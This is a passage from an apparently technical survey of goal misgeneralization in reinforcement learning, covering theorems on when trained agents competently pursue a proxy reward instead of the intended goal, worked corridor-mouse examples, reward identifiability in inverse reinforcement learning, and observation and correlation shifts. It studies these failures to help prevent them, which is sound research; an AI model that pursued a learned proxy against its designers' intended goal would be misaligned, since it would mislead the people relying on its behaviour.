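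Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues gives a condition under which approximate training permits goal misgeneralization. As before, α and β are the probabilities of C-distinguishing contexts in training and at deployment. The theorem applies when rewards are scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may produce any policy whose expected return on the goal is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is, at deployment, optimal for the proxy but more than βC below the best return on the goal.

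The proof constructs the policy. In non-distinguishing contexts, the policy pursues the proxy optimally, which is also optimal for the goal, so it loses nothing. In each C-distinguishing context, it follows one of the proxy-optimal policies that lose more than C. In training, it loses at most 1 in a fraction α of contexts and nothing in the rest, so its overall loss is at most α, which is within ε. At deployment, it loses more than C in a fraction β of contexts.

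With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is half the tolerance, and more than 0.8 out of a possible 1 at deployment. The mouse in the last corridor example is one such policy, with losses of 0.009 and 0.9. If α = 0, training leaves out distinguishing contexts, and the theorem applies even when ε = 0, so perfect optimisation doesn't help.

The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient but not necessary. The corridor mouse loses 0.9 in each distinguishing context, so it stays within a tolerance of 0.02 until α reaches about 0.022. Above that, a near-optimal mouse can't always ignore the cheese in cell 0. But if there are many distinguishing contexts, it could handle most of them correctly and fail in a few, and deployment might consist of those few.

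This result describes what training fails to rule out. The same construction would work for a mouse that stands still whenever the cheese is in cell 0, which would be a capability failure. Many policies that do fetch the cheese are also within ε of optimal. Which of these policies a training run produces depends on inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of the model. Their experiments, which vary how rare distinguishing contexts are, give more direct evidence about which policies training produces.

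### Minimising the worst-case regret

Theorem 2 concerns a different training objective. Instead of maximising average return on a fixed distribution of contexts, training looks for a policy whose regret is low even on the distribution that is worst for it:

minimise over π: max_Λ G^R(π; Λ),

where Λ ranges over all distributions on the available contexts. The theorem states that if a policy comes within ε of this minimum, its expected return on the goal at deployment is within ε of the best possible. The values of α and β make no difference.

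A policy that sees the context can act optimally in each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every distribution, including the deployment distribution. The corridor mouse that runs to cell 5 is far from the minimum. Its regret is 0.9 on its worst distribution, which always puts the cheese in cell 0, however rarely the cheese would otherwise be there.

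Conversely, any policy that is within ε of optimal on every distribution of contexts has a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, so it satisfies this objective even if another training method finds it. If the search for the worst distribution can miss the true maximum by up to δ, the guaranteed bound becomes ε + δ.

The bound weakens more when the agent can't see the context. The mouse in the earlier example can't tell whether the cheese is in cell 0 or cell 3. Its regret is 0.154 if it goes left first and the cheese is in cell 3, and 0.310 if it goes right first and the cheese is in cell 0. To minimise its worst-case regret, it should go left about two-thirds of the time and right otherwise, which gives an expected regret of 0.103 in either case. If the cheese at deployment is always in cell 0, a mouse that always went left would have no regret, but the mixed strategy is still optimal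 under the worst-case objective, so the bound has to allow for the extra 0.103. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined version of the objective could fix this.

The theorem also assumes that distinguishing contexts are available for training. The designers needn't know what the proxy is or which contexts distinguish it from the goal, but they need a way to generate those contexts, such as a simulator that can put the cheese anywhere. If every context available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the worst case over those contexts doesn't penalize pursuing the proxy, and the theorem doesn't cover contexts that first appear in deployment.

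Those contexts must also be rewarded correctly. If the designers always expected the cheese to be in the corner and wrote code that rewards the mouse for getting there, moving the cheese in training would only reinforce the proxy. Designers may well make such mistakes in unusual situations, because they had less reason to think about them. This seems the harder assumption to check, since a careless specification is most likely to be wrong in the contexts where the goal and proxy differ.

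Both theorems apply to any shift in how often contexts occur, including shifts between contexts with different transition functions. The proofs use only each policy's return in each context, so it doesn't matter whether returns differ because the cheese is in a different place or because the floor is icy.

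## What can be proved about dynamics shifts

The preservation result for start states assumes a fixed transition function T. When T changes, the goal and proxy can decouple even if training covered every state, because a policy is optimal only for particular dynamics.

### The long way to A

A mouse starts in a cell S, one step from each of two terminal states, A and B. A gives a reward of 1 under both the goal and the proxy. B gives 0.5 under the goal and 0.9 under the proxy. A three-cell passage also leads to A, and the mouse can only walk forward in it. In training, no step leads from S into the passage, but some episodes start inside it, so training covers every state. The goal and the proxy have the same optimal action in every state, because moving to A is best at S under both and the mouse has no choice in the passage.

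Suppose the step that used to lead from S to A now leads into the passage, so that A is four steps away. A reward on the first step is not discounted, so a reward on the fourth is multiplied by 0.9³, and A is now worth 0.729 from S. B is worth 0.5 under the goal and 0.9 under the proxy, so A is still the better choice under the goal but not under the proxy. A mouse that pursues the proxy therefore goes to B and loses 0.229 in goal value.

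In training, A was the best option under both the goal and the proxy, but it beat B by 0.5 under the goal and by only 0.1 under the proxy. A delay therefore reverses the proxy's ranking before the goal's. The table gives results for other distances.

| Steps from S to A | Value of A | Goal favours | Proxy favours | Highest regret of a proxy-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | A | 0 |
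| 2 | 0.9 | A | A or B | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.729 | A | B | 0.229 |
| 7 | 0.531 | A | B | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.478 | B | B | 0 |

A larger change in the dynamics isn't necessarily worse. Regret is highest when A moves by a single step, and once A is eight steps away, the goal and proxy agree again, this time on B.

A shift can also decouple the goal from the proxy without changing the distance to A. If A stays one step away but the step succeeds only with probability p, and otherwise ends the episode with no reward, then A is worth p. The goal and proxy are decoupled when p is above 0.5 and no higher than 0.9. A change in the discount factor can have the same effect. With A four steps away and a discount factor of 0.99, A is worth 0.970 and is the best choice under both rewards, but at a discount factor of 0.9 the best choice differs between them.

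### Opening a sealed room

New dynamics can also let the mouse reach states it couldn't before. Suppose the maze has a sealed room where C has reward 0 under the goal and 2 under the proxy, and D has reward 0.5 under both. Outside the room, the goal and proxy agree. If the dynamics change so that the mouse can pass through walls, a mouse that pursues the proxy will head for C.

The trade-off between A and B hasn't changed in this case. Goal and proxy already disagreed inside the room, but no training episode reached it. This is a problem of missing coverage, exposed by new dynamics instead of new starting states. Starting some training episodes in the room would have revealed the disagreement. More starting states would not help with the long way to A, because training already included every state, and only experience of other dynamics could help.

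The two problems can overlap. If C were the only thing in the sealed room, a mouse that started there would earn 0 on the goal whatever it did, so training would never penalise it for going to C. The disagreement would appear only once the mouse could choose between C and something outside the room.

### Rewards that agree under all dynamics

Some pairs of rewards stay coupled however T changes. The simplest pair is a reward and a positive constant multiple of it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a less obvious case, potential shaping, which turns R into R̃ by adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. The potential Φ must equal 0 at terminal states.

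In potential shaping, later penalties cancel the extra reward for entering a state with higher potential. Suppose a doorway has a potential of 0.5, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. The mouse receives an extra 0.45 for entering the doorway and loses 0.5 if it leaves on the next step. Discounted by one step, that loss is worth 0.45, so it cancels the gain. If the mouse instead stays in the doorway for an endless episode, it loses 0.05 per step, and the discounted total of those losses is also 0.45.

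Along every trajectory, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so these terms cancel and leave only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state. All trajectories from s₀ therefore change in value by the same amount. T affects only how likely each trajectory is, so R and R̃ have the same optimal policies under every T.

Extra rewards without this structure can favour the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle that should ride along a row of states to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 100, every earlier step earns −1, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the bicycle does better to go back and forth for ever. With potentials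 of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a step back also loses 3, and each step forward and back totals −2, as it did before the designer added any rewards. Klassen quotes an experiment from 1998 in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for driving towards the goal and not punished for driving away, circled its starting point.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward can make a suboptimal policy look optimal without further assumptions about the MDP. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the converse assumes complete transition dynamics, an assumption that later work weakened.

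Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exception in which two rewards rank all policies alike under every T, although shaping and scaling can't turn one into the other. Each reward is nonzero only when the agent takes one particular action in one particular state. The first gives 1 if the agent then stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to another, while the second gives 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving. Under any dynamics, a policy's return is a positive constant times the discounted number of times it takes that action in that state, so both rewards rank policies by that number. Coupling is a weaker condition than ranking all policies alike. It requires only that proxy-optimal policies be goal-optimal, so a goal that gives the same reward for everything is coupled to any proxy.

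### Rewards that agree under one set of dynamics

Many more pairs of rewards agree only while T stays as it is. Skalse and colleagues describe a change of reward they call *S'-redistribution*, after the symbol for the random next state. Two rewards differ by S'-redistribution under T if, for every state s and action a, they have the same average over next states:

E[R(s, a, S')] = E[R̃(s, a, S')], with S' drawn from T(s, a).

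Suppose a mouse can press a button that gives a reward of 0.4 under both R and R̃, or pull a lever that opens a left door or a right door with equal probability. R gives 1 for the left door and 0 for the right, and R̃ gives the reverse. The lever has an expected reward of 0.5 under both, so it is the better choice under both. If the lever is then rebuilt to open the left door nine times out of ten, its expected reward becomes 0.9 under R and 0.1 under R̃. A mouse that pursues R̃ now presses the button and gets 0.4 under R, which is 0.5 less than it would expect from the lever.

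A step that T makes impossible has no effect on the average, so S'-redistribution can give it any reward. This is why the proxy fails on the long way to A. In training, the proxy is 0.2 times the goal plus a bonus of 0.8 for finishing at either A or B. The bonus is potential shaping on every step except the one from S into the passage, which never happens in training. A properly shaped reward would give about 0.217 for that step, and A would then be worth about 0.946 under the new dynamics, compared with 0.9 for B. The proxy gives no reward for the step, so B has the higher value under the proxy.

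Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way under a given T and discount factor exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. The A and B proxy therefore ranks every policy in training just as the goal does. This is a stronger condition than coupling, but the proxy can still decouple from the goal when T changes.

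Skalse and colleagues prove that such rewards can differ by any amount at deployment. For any training dynamics, any deployment dynamics, and any choice of number for each state and action where the two dynamics differ, some S'-redistribution of the true reward leaves every training average unchanged and has the chosen numbers as its deployment averages. The proof uses two linear equations for each state and action, one for the training average and one for the deployment average. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are linearly independent.

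The solution may be a reward with extreme values, though. If the lever's odds change from 50–50 to 51–49 in favour of the left door, a reward that makes the lever worth 0.5 before the change and −10 after it must assign −524.5 to the left door and 525.5 to the right.

### Inferring a reward and using it elsewhere

These ambiguities matter for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. It is appealing because the inferred reward might still be useful in a new environment where a copied policy would fail. Skalse and Abate ask when an inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one after a change in dynamics or discounting.

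They show that if the new dynamics differ from the old at all, no such guarantee is possible for any model of behaviour that S'-redistribution leaves unchanged. This includes the three standard models: an expert who always acts optimally, one who chooses better actions with higher probability, and one who maximises return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. They also measure the ambiguity on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, where one ranking is the reverse of the other. Under the new dynamics, the distance between rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour reaches 1, even if the change affects only one state.

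The paper's example is a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. When the agent tries to go right, it moves right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward that fits the example gives 3 for a step straight to the right and 0 for a diagonal step. Another gives −3 for a step straight to the right and 3 for either diagonal step to the right. Both average 1 when the agent tries to go right. If steps to the left have the same values with the signs reversed, the two rewards have equal averages for every action. On a grid that isn't slippery, the agent always moves straight, so its best action is to go right under the first reward and left under the second.

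The result for discounting has a similar cause. Potential shaping cancels only if it is built with the agent's discount factor. Consider an agent that can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or through s₁. Add γ₁X to the reward for entering s₁, and subtract X from the reward for leaving it. An agent with discount factor γ₁ has no reason to change its behaviour. For an agent with discount factor γ₂, the value of the detour changes by (γ₁ − γ₂)X. With γ₁ = 0.9, γ₂ = 0.95 and X = 100, the detour becomes worse by 5, which could easily reverse the choice. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour under one discount factor therefore isn't enough to determine the optimal policies under another, except in environments where actions don't affect the next state.

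These worst-case results all show that some reward fits the training behaviour and fails later, not that an algorithm would infer that reward. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm is biased towards simple rewards, one could seek guarantees that hold with high probability. Such guarantees would still require that simple rewards with the same training behaviour agree closely enough at deployment. The A and B proxy is about as simple as the goal, so a bias towards simplicity wouldn't necessarily exclude it.

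### Angles between dynamics

If one set of dynamics leaves the reward ambiguous, an obvious remedy is to observe the same expert under different dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much this helps. They assume the expert maximises return plus a bonus for randomness. It therefore takes every action with some probability, and those probabilities show how strongly it prefers one action to another.

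The A and B example shows why this helps. With A one step away, the expert's choices show that A is better than B by 0.5, but not whether both also carry a finishing bonus c. If c were 1, the reward would be 2 for A and 1.5 for B. At four steps, A would then be worth only 1.458, so B would be better. With A four steps away, A's advantage over B is 0.729(1 + c) − (0.5 + c), or 0.229 − 0.271c, so measuring that advantage from the expert's choices determines c.

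How precisely we can determine c depends on how much the second set of dynamics differs from the first. If we can measure the advantage only to within 0.02, the four-step maze lets us determine c to within about 0.07. In a maze with A two steps away, the advantage is 0.4 − 0.1c, so the same error lets us determine c only to within 0.2.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour generalise this with *principal angles*. In their setting, reward depends only on the state and action, not on the next state. Skalse and colleagues observe that S'-redistribution then disappears. The ambiguity remains in another form, because the shaping term for an action has to use the average potential of the next state, which depends on the dynamics. Each set of dynamics P therefore has its own subspace U_P of reward changes that leave behaviour the same.

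One can picture each expert as narrowing the possible rewards to a line, which widens into a band when data is limited. If two bands cross at a wide angle, they overlap in a small diamond, which fixes the reward quite precisely. If they are nearly parallel, the overlap is a long sliver, and very different behaviour may be optimal in a third environment under the rewards at its opposite ends.

Formally, the first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. The first angle between two sets of dynamics is always 0, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour and so belongs to both subspaces. The second angle, θ₂, is the one that matters when learning from two experts. If both are within ε̂ of optimal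 for the inferred reward, then a policy optimised for that reward loses at most

ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

under any dynamics whatsoever, where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem and on the bonus for randomness. Reducing θ₂ from 60 degrees to 6 makes this bound about 91 times weaker.

Earlier work had required only that θ₂ be greater than 0, which suffices if one knows the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a counterexample showing that it does not suffice with finite data. The experts want to be in state 1 rather than state 0, but in both training environments actions have almost no effect on the next state, so the experts would behave almost the same if they wanted state 0. The opposite reward therefore fits their behavior nearly perfectly. In a new environment where actions matter, that reward leads the agent towards the wrong state.

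They also prove a guarantee for learning from a single expert under dynamics P₀. The loss under new dynamics P is at most

(2/η) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max) },

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between P₀ and P, and D is the greatest distance between any two candidate rewards. Angles are small when dynamics are similar, so a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to nearby dynamics.

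This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's, which rules out guarantees even for tiny changes, because the two use different assumptions and criteria. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size that can depend on the next state, and they compare whole rankings of policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the candidate rewards, which excludes the lever with payoffs in the hundreds, and they tolerate a small loss. Both pairs agree that exact transfer from one expert is impossible in general.

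The bound's constants are a serious weakness in practice. With the most common bonus for randomness, the bound grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and it also grows as the expert becomes less random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour did find the predicted pattern in a small gridworld experiment. They inferred a reward from two experts, one with wind along the north-south axis and the other with wind across it, then tested it with the wind reversed and with no wind but the actions rearranged. The inferred reward transferred better when stronger wind made the experts' environments more different.

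### Choosing which dynamics to learn from

Expert demonstrations are often hard to collect, while changing a simulator or moving objects in a laboratory may be easy. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the algorithm choose the dynamics for each demonstration from a fixed list.

The algorithm warms up by taking each item on the list in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it chooses the dynamics that would provide the most new information, measured by how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in the reward. Changes the algorithm is still uncertain about get more weight, so dynamics that would only repeat what earlier demonstrations revealed score low.

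Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the worst loss over all the listed dynamics. After the warm-up, the bound falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent features of the reward the list can reveal, and the length of the list affects only the warm-up. If the algorithm instead kept taking the items in turn, the corresponding bound would grow with the length of the list.

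For dynamics that aren't on the list, the bound has an extra term for features of the reward that matter under the new dynamics but that no listed dynamics reveal. The only way to reduce this term is to use a better list, because adding demonstrations has no effect on it.

In one set of experiments, Villin and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and gave each method 100 demonstrations. The list had ten sets of dynamics, which differed from one another either by about the same amount ("uniform") or by varying amounts ("arbitrary"). The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

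| Method | Uniform list | Arbitrary list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design, an earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each item in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred under one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's actions under one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the uniform list, most of the benefit came from using several sets of dynamics, and choosing among them added little. The choice mattered much more on the arbitrary list. A reward inferred under one set of dynamics did worse than copying the expert's actions, so inferring a reward isn't always a better way to transfer behaviour.

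Villin and colleagues also used 100 mazes with randomly placed walls and three possible destinations. Choosing mazes actively from the start achieved with 20 demonstrations what taking mazes in turn achieved with 100. The active method often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any destination. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach.

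The version without a warm-up did best in these tests, although the guarantee requires one. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal with a known degree of randomness. A suboptimal expert only adds an error proportional to its suboptimality. All the test environments were small enough to solve exactly.

### From inferred rewards to trained agents

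The transfer theorems concern an algorithm that infers a reward from an expert and then computes the best policy for that reward under the new dynamics. An agent trained by reinforcement learning receives the reward directly, but the set of rewards consistent with training behaviour still applies. If the agent acts optimally in training, its behaviour fits every reward in that set equally well, and any of them that new dynamics decouple from the goal is a possible proxy. The theorems don't show which of these rewards, if any, a trained network pursues.

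A trained agent may also fail to respond to the new dynamics. A mouse that can't tell that A is now four steps away may set off for A out of habit. It would then do what its designers want, even though the shift has decoupled the goal from the proxy.

The argument for training under several sets of dynamics also applies only partly to trained agents. It relies on an expert whose randomness reveals how strongly it prefers one option to another, whereas an optimal policy reveals only which option is best. If A is one step away in half the training mazes and eight steps away in the rest, goal and proxy agree in all of them, and a perfectly trained mouse could be pursuing either. They disagree when A is four steps away. Varying the dynamics therefore helps rule out a proxy in a trained agent only if some of the training mazes are distinguishing contexts.

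## What follows formally for observations and reward-irrelevant features

An observation shift changes only how the maze looks, so whether it can decouple the goal from the proxy depends on what the proxy rewards. "Reach the upper right corner" is a *state-defined* proxy because its reward depends on where the mouse is, while the reward for "reach something yellow", an *appearance-defined* proxy, depends on how things look. As long as the mouse's view still reveals the underlying state, repainting the maze can decouple the goal from the appearance-defined proxy but not from the state-defined one.

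### Repainting the maze

Suppose each underlying state produces a distinct observation, both before and after the shift. A policy maps observations to actions, so composing it with the observation function φ gives a rule b that maps states to actions.

1. Every rule b is available before the shift, because a policy can work out s from the picture φ(s) and take the action b(s). It is also available afterwards, through a policy that does the same with the new picture.
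2. The return of a rule depends on the start states, the transition function and the reward. The shift changes none of these if the reward is a function of underlying states.
3. The same rules are therefore optimal for the goal before and after the shift, and likewise for a state-defined proxy. Distinguishing contexts stay distinguishing, and the others stay as they were.

This result is about which behaviour the goal and proxy favour. It doesn't predict what a trained network will do, because the network has learned to respond to the old images and may do almost anything when it sees new ones. For example, an agent got stuck when Shah and colleagues flipped its view, even though the flip hid nothing and a policy that flipped the image back would have done as well as before.

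If the new view hides part of the state, even a state-defined proxy can favor a different policy from the goal. Suppose the cheese is behind a left or a right door with equal probability, and a sign shows which. Cheese on the left is worth 1 under both rewards, while cheese on the right is worth 0.5 under the goal and 2 under the proxy. When the sign is lit, following it is best under both rewards. If the sign goes dark, the mouse has to guess. Going left then averages 0.5 under both rewards, while going right averages 0.25 under the goal and 1 under the proxy. A mouse that pursues the proxy therefore goes right and averages 0.25 less goal reward than the best blind policy. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, prove a related limit on how well any policy's value can be estimated when different states look the same. The average error is at least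 the smallest gap between two unequal state values, multiplied by the probability of mistaking the state.

### A rival in the old colour

In the six-cell corridor, the mouse starts in cell 1, and the proxy now gives a reward of 1 the first time the mouse reaches something yellow. The table shows what happens when someone paints the cheese white.

| Cheese | Other object | Regret of proxy-optimal policies |
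|---|---|---|
| yellow, in cell 0 | none | 0 |
| white, in cell 0 | none | 0 to 0.90 |
| white, in cell 0 | yellow ball in cell 5 | 0.51 to 0.90 |
| white, in cell 3 | yellow ball in cell 5 | 0 |

In the second row, the paint has made the context distinguishing by the definition that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, but only trivially. With nothing yellow left, every policy scores 0 on the proxy, so fetching the cheese and never moving are both proxy-optimal, and the proxy no longer predicts what the mouse will do. A mouse that had learned to go to yellow things might wander, stop, or head for whatever looked most similar. Even if it searched the corridor efficiently, it would have nothing to reach, and an observer would probably record a capability failure.

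In the third row, every proxy-optimal policy heads right first and loses at least 0.51. An agent can therefore competently pursue a proxy defined by appearance only if there is a *rival object*, a reachable object that has the old appearance but isn't the goal. The rival must also draw the mouse away from the goal, which doesn't happen in the fourth row because the mouse eats the cheese on its way to the ball.

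An observation shift can supply a rival only by repainting something already in the maze, since adding a ball changes the start state. Even without a rival, the condition doesn't guarantee a capability failure. A mouse may have learned to respond to shape as well as colour, so a white wedge of cheese could still attract it. Brown and Young test agents in mazes with two objects and record how often the agent reaches neither, which helps to show whether it is pursuing a rival or nothing at all.

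### When a picture identifies the state

A *block MDP* has a finite set of hidden states, and each state s produces observations from its own set X_s. These sets don't overlap, so each observation identifies one state, although one state can have many observations. For instance, the same maze might look different in morning and evening light.

Zhang and colleagues extend this to a family of environments that share states, actions and dynamics but produce observations differently. They require that if two environments can produce the same observation, it comes from the same state in both.

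That requirement excludes some colour swaps. Suppose the cheese is a yellow disc and a ball is a white disc, and the shift exchanges their colours. A yellow disc on the left meant the cheese was there before the shift, but means the ball is there afterwards. Each picture still identifies the state within a given environment, but no policy that sees only the current picture can fetch the cheese in both environments. The mouse would then fail for lack of information, whatever its goal. In a fair test, the rival object should take on only part of the cheese's old appearance. For example, if the cheese is a wedge and the ball is round, the mouse can still tell them apart by shape after their colours are swapped.

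At the other extreme, Zhang and colleagues note that the problem can become arbitrarily difficult if the environments have no observations in common, because training then provides no direct information about how to interpret the new observations. If the agent does learn to decode observations into states, the rest is comparatively easy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the problem then reduces to one with a small table of states, and that learning the decoder multiplies the amount of data required without changing how that amount scales.

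### Which features an agent can ignore

*Bisimulation* is a way of merging states that differ only in details that don't matter. It sorts states into groups such that, for any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group, every action a and every group G,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a),

where P(G | s, a) is the probability that the next state is in G. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot washing dishes. It needs to know where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but new wallpaper changes nothing relevant to the task. Putting every state in a group of its own satisfies the definition trivially, so the useful version is the one with the fewest groups.

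Three features of a maze show what this version keeps:

- A lamp changes colour by itself and affects nothing else. Bisimulation merges states that differ only in its colour.
- Ice on the floor earns no reward, but it changes where the mouse ends up. Bisimulation keeps icy and dry mazes apart if the ice affects the mouse's chances of reaching the cheese.
- The mouse can push a dead leaf around, but the leaf never blocks its way. Bisimulation ignores the leaf, even though the mouse's actions affect it.

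A search for features that predict immediate reward would miss ice. Zhang and colleagues note a similar problem in CartPole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole. The immediate reward depends only on position and angle, but future rewards also depend on the two velocities. They prove that, under their assumptions, it is enough to keep the variables that directly affect reward, the variables that affect those, and so on.

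Some recent methods group features or states differently. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent's representation into four groups, according to whether a feature is controllable and whether it is relevant to reward. The leaf belongs with the controllable, irrelevant features. The method learns relevance by predicting the immediate reward, so nothing forces the ice into a reward-relevant group. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) drops the reward condition and compares states by how they evolve under the same actions, so that one representation can serve several tasks. The transition condition alone would also allow all states to merge into one group, so something else in training has to keep them apart.

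Bisimulation shows which proxies a change of feature can affect. Suppose one grouping of states satisfies the bisimulation conditions for both the goal and the proxy, and two starting states belong to the same group. The same actions are then optimal from both, and proxy-optimal behaviour reaches the same groups. Any proxy-optimal action that is a mistake under the goal after one start has a counterpart after the other, so goal and proxy are coupled from both starts or from neither. Changing the lamp's colour therefore can't decouple "reach the cheese" from "reach the corner", but it can decouple "reach the cheese" from "go where the lamp points", because that proxy gives different rewards in states that are equivalent under the goal. Ice can change the best routes, so it can decouple goal and proxy even when neither reward depends on it, as the longer route to A did.

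A learned representation may not recover the right groups, though. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the mouse's position predicts the reward perfectly, and an encoder can ignore the cheese without becoming less accurate. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder to keep whatever helps to predict rewards and the encoder's own next output. The paper proves that the ideal encoder gives a bisimulation if the training data cover all histories and actions. The proof doesn't show that the encoder discards distractions, since an encoder that remembers everything satisfies the same conditions. Limiting the encoder's capacity pushes it to discard them, but the theory doesn't cover that limit. The method worked fairly well in a robot task with 88 possible backgrounds, where 8% of a frame's nearest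 neighbours in the representation shared its background, compared with 41% for a method that reconstructs images.

An alternative to groups is a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states behave. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* proves that an exact metric assigns zero distance to observations that differ only in irrelevant noise. The paper also tests the approximate metrics that agents learn. When their effect was isolated from other parts of the training methods, these metrics improved noise filtering only marginally.

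### The lamp and the cheese

Suppose the mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. A lamp is red (z = 1) or green (z = 0). In training, the cheese is on the right in 95% of episodes with a red lamp and on the left in 95% of episodes with a green one. The proxy rewards going right on red and left on green. The mouse can see the cheese, so it doesn't need the lamp to find it.

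A maze is distinguishing exactly when lamp and cheese disagree, which happens in 5% of training episodes. Now let the lamp be red in 90% of episodes instead of 50%, with each colour as reliable as before. The cheese is then on the right with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. The covariance of lamp and location is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and their correlation is

0.081 / √(0.09 × 0.1204) ≈ 0.78,

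down from 0.90. But lamp and cheese still disagree in 5% of episodes, so a mouse that follows the lamp loses the cheese exactly as often as in training.

| Deployment | Lamp red | Cheese on the right | Lamp and cheese agree | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 50% | 50% | 95% | 0.90 |
| Red more common | 90% | 86% | 95% | 0.78 |
| Independent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Independent, red more common | 90% | 86% | 79% | 0 |
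| Association reversed | 50% | 50% | 5% | −0.90 |

Reversing the association decouples goal and proxy almost completely. The two rows with zero correlation differ a lot in how often the lamp misleads the mouse, because two independent variables still agree often if both usually take the same value. That frequency depends on the *joint* distribution of lamp and location (how often each combination occurs), and the lamp's *marginal* distribution (how often it is red) isn't enough to determine it.

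A change in the marginal distribution can still force a change in the joint distribution. If red lamps rise to 90% while the cheese stays evenly split between the two ends, lamp and cheese can agree at most 60% of the time. The colours might also differ in reliability. If red is always correct and green is correct 90% of the time, the lamp is correct 95% of the time when the colours are equally common, but a deployment with only green lamps doubles the rate of disagreement from 5% to 10%.

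Designers don't fully control the joint distribution, because an agent's habits can also create correlations. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) finds that training with the advantage function, which scores an action relative to what the agent expects from its situation, weakens these correlations by giving less weight to the actions the current policy takes most often.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

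Research on image classification makes a similar distinction. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, consider features that don't determine the correct label y. A *diversity shift* involves values of such a feature that occur only in training or only in testing. A *correlation shift* involves values that occur in both but go with different labels. For a feature with separate values z, training distribution p and test distribution q, the two measures are

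D_div = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over values that occur in only one of them, and

D_cor = ½ Σ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, summed over values that occur in both.

Both shifts range from 0 to 1. If y is the side with the cheese, reversing the lamp's association gives a correlation shift of 0.9 and no diversity shift. A lamp that is always blue at deployment gives a diversity shift of 1 and leaves the lamp proxy with nothing to reward, as white paint did for "reach something yellow". Correlation shifts are therefore more likely to produce competent pursuit of a proxy, because the old cue is still present but now indicates the wrong value of y.

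Making red lamps more common gives 0 on both measures, which fits the finding that this shift doesn't decouple anything. However, Ye and colleagues assume that labels are as frequent in testing as in training, and here the cheese is on the right in 50% of training episodes but 86% of deployment episodes. They suggest reweighting the data to restore the assumption. Weighting the two sides equally at deployment gives a correlation shift of about 0.13, and lamp and cheese disagree in 16% of the reweighted episodes. Whether the shift counts as decoupling therefore depends on whether one cares about the episodes that will actually occur or about performance on each side.

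D_cor also doesn't show the direction of a shift. If the lamp became perfectly reliable, the correlation shift would be 0.05, although goal and proxy would agree more often than before. The scheme doesn't cover mazes where the cheese never leaves its corner during training, because the correct answer doesn't vary. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction, and adds that a correlation shift can come from a hidden variable that drives both the irrelevant feature and the label.

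### What invariance methods need

If an irrelevant feature's association with the goal varies between training environments, an algorithm such as *invariant causal prediction* can search for features that predict reward equally well in all of them. Suppose the lamp marks the cheese's location in 95% of one set of mazes and 80% of another. Following the lamp fails at different rates in the two sets, while going to the cheese works in both.

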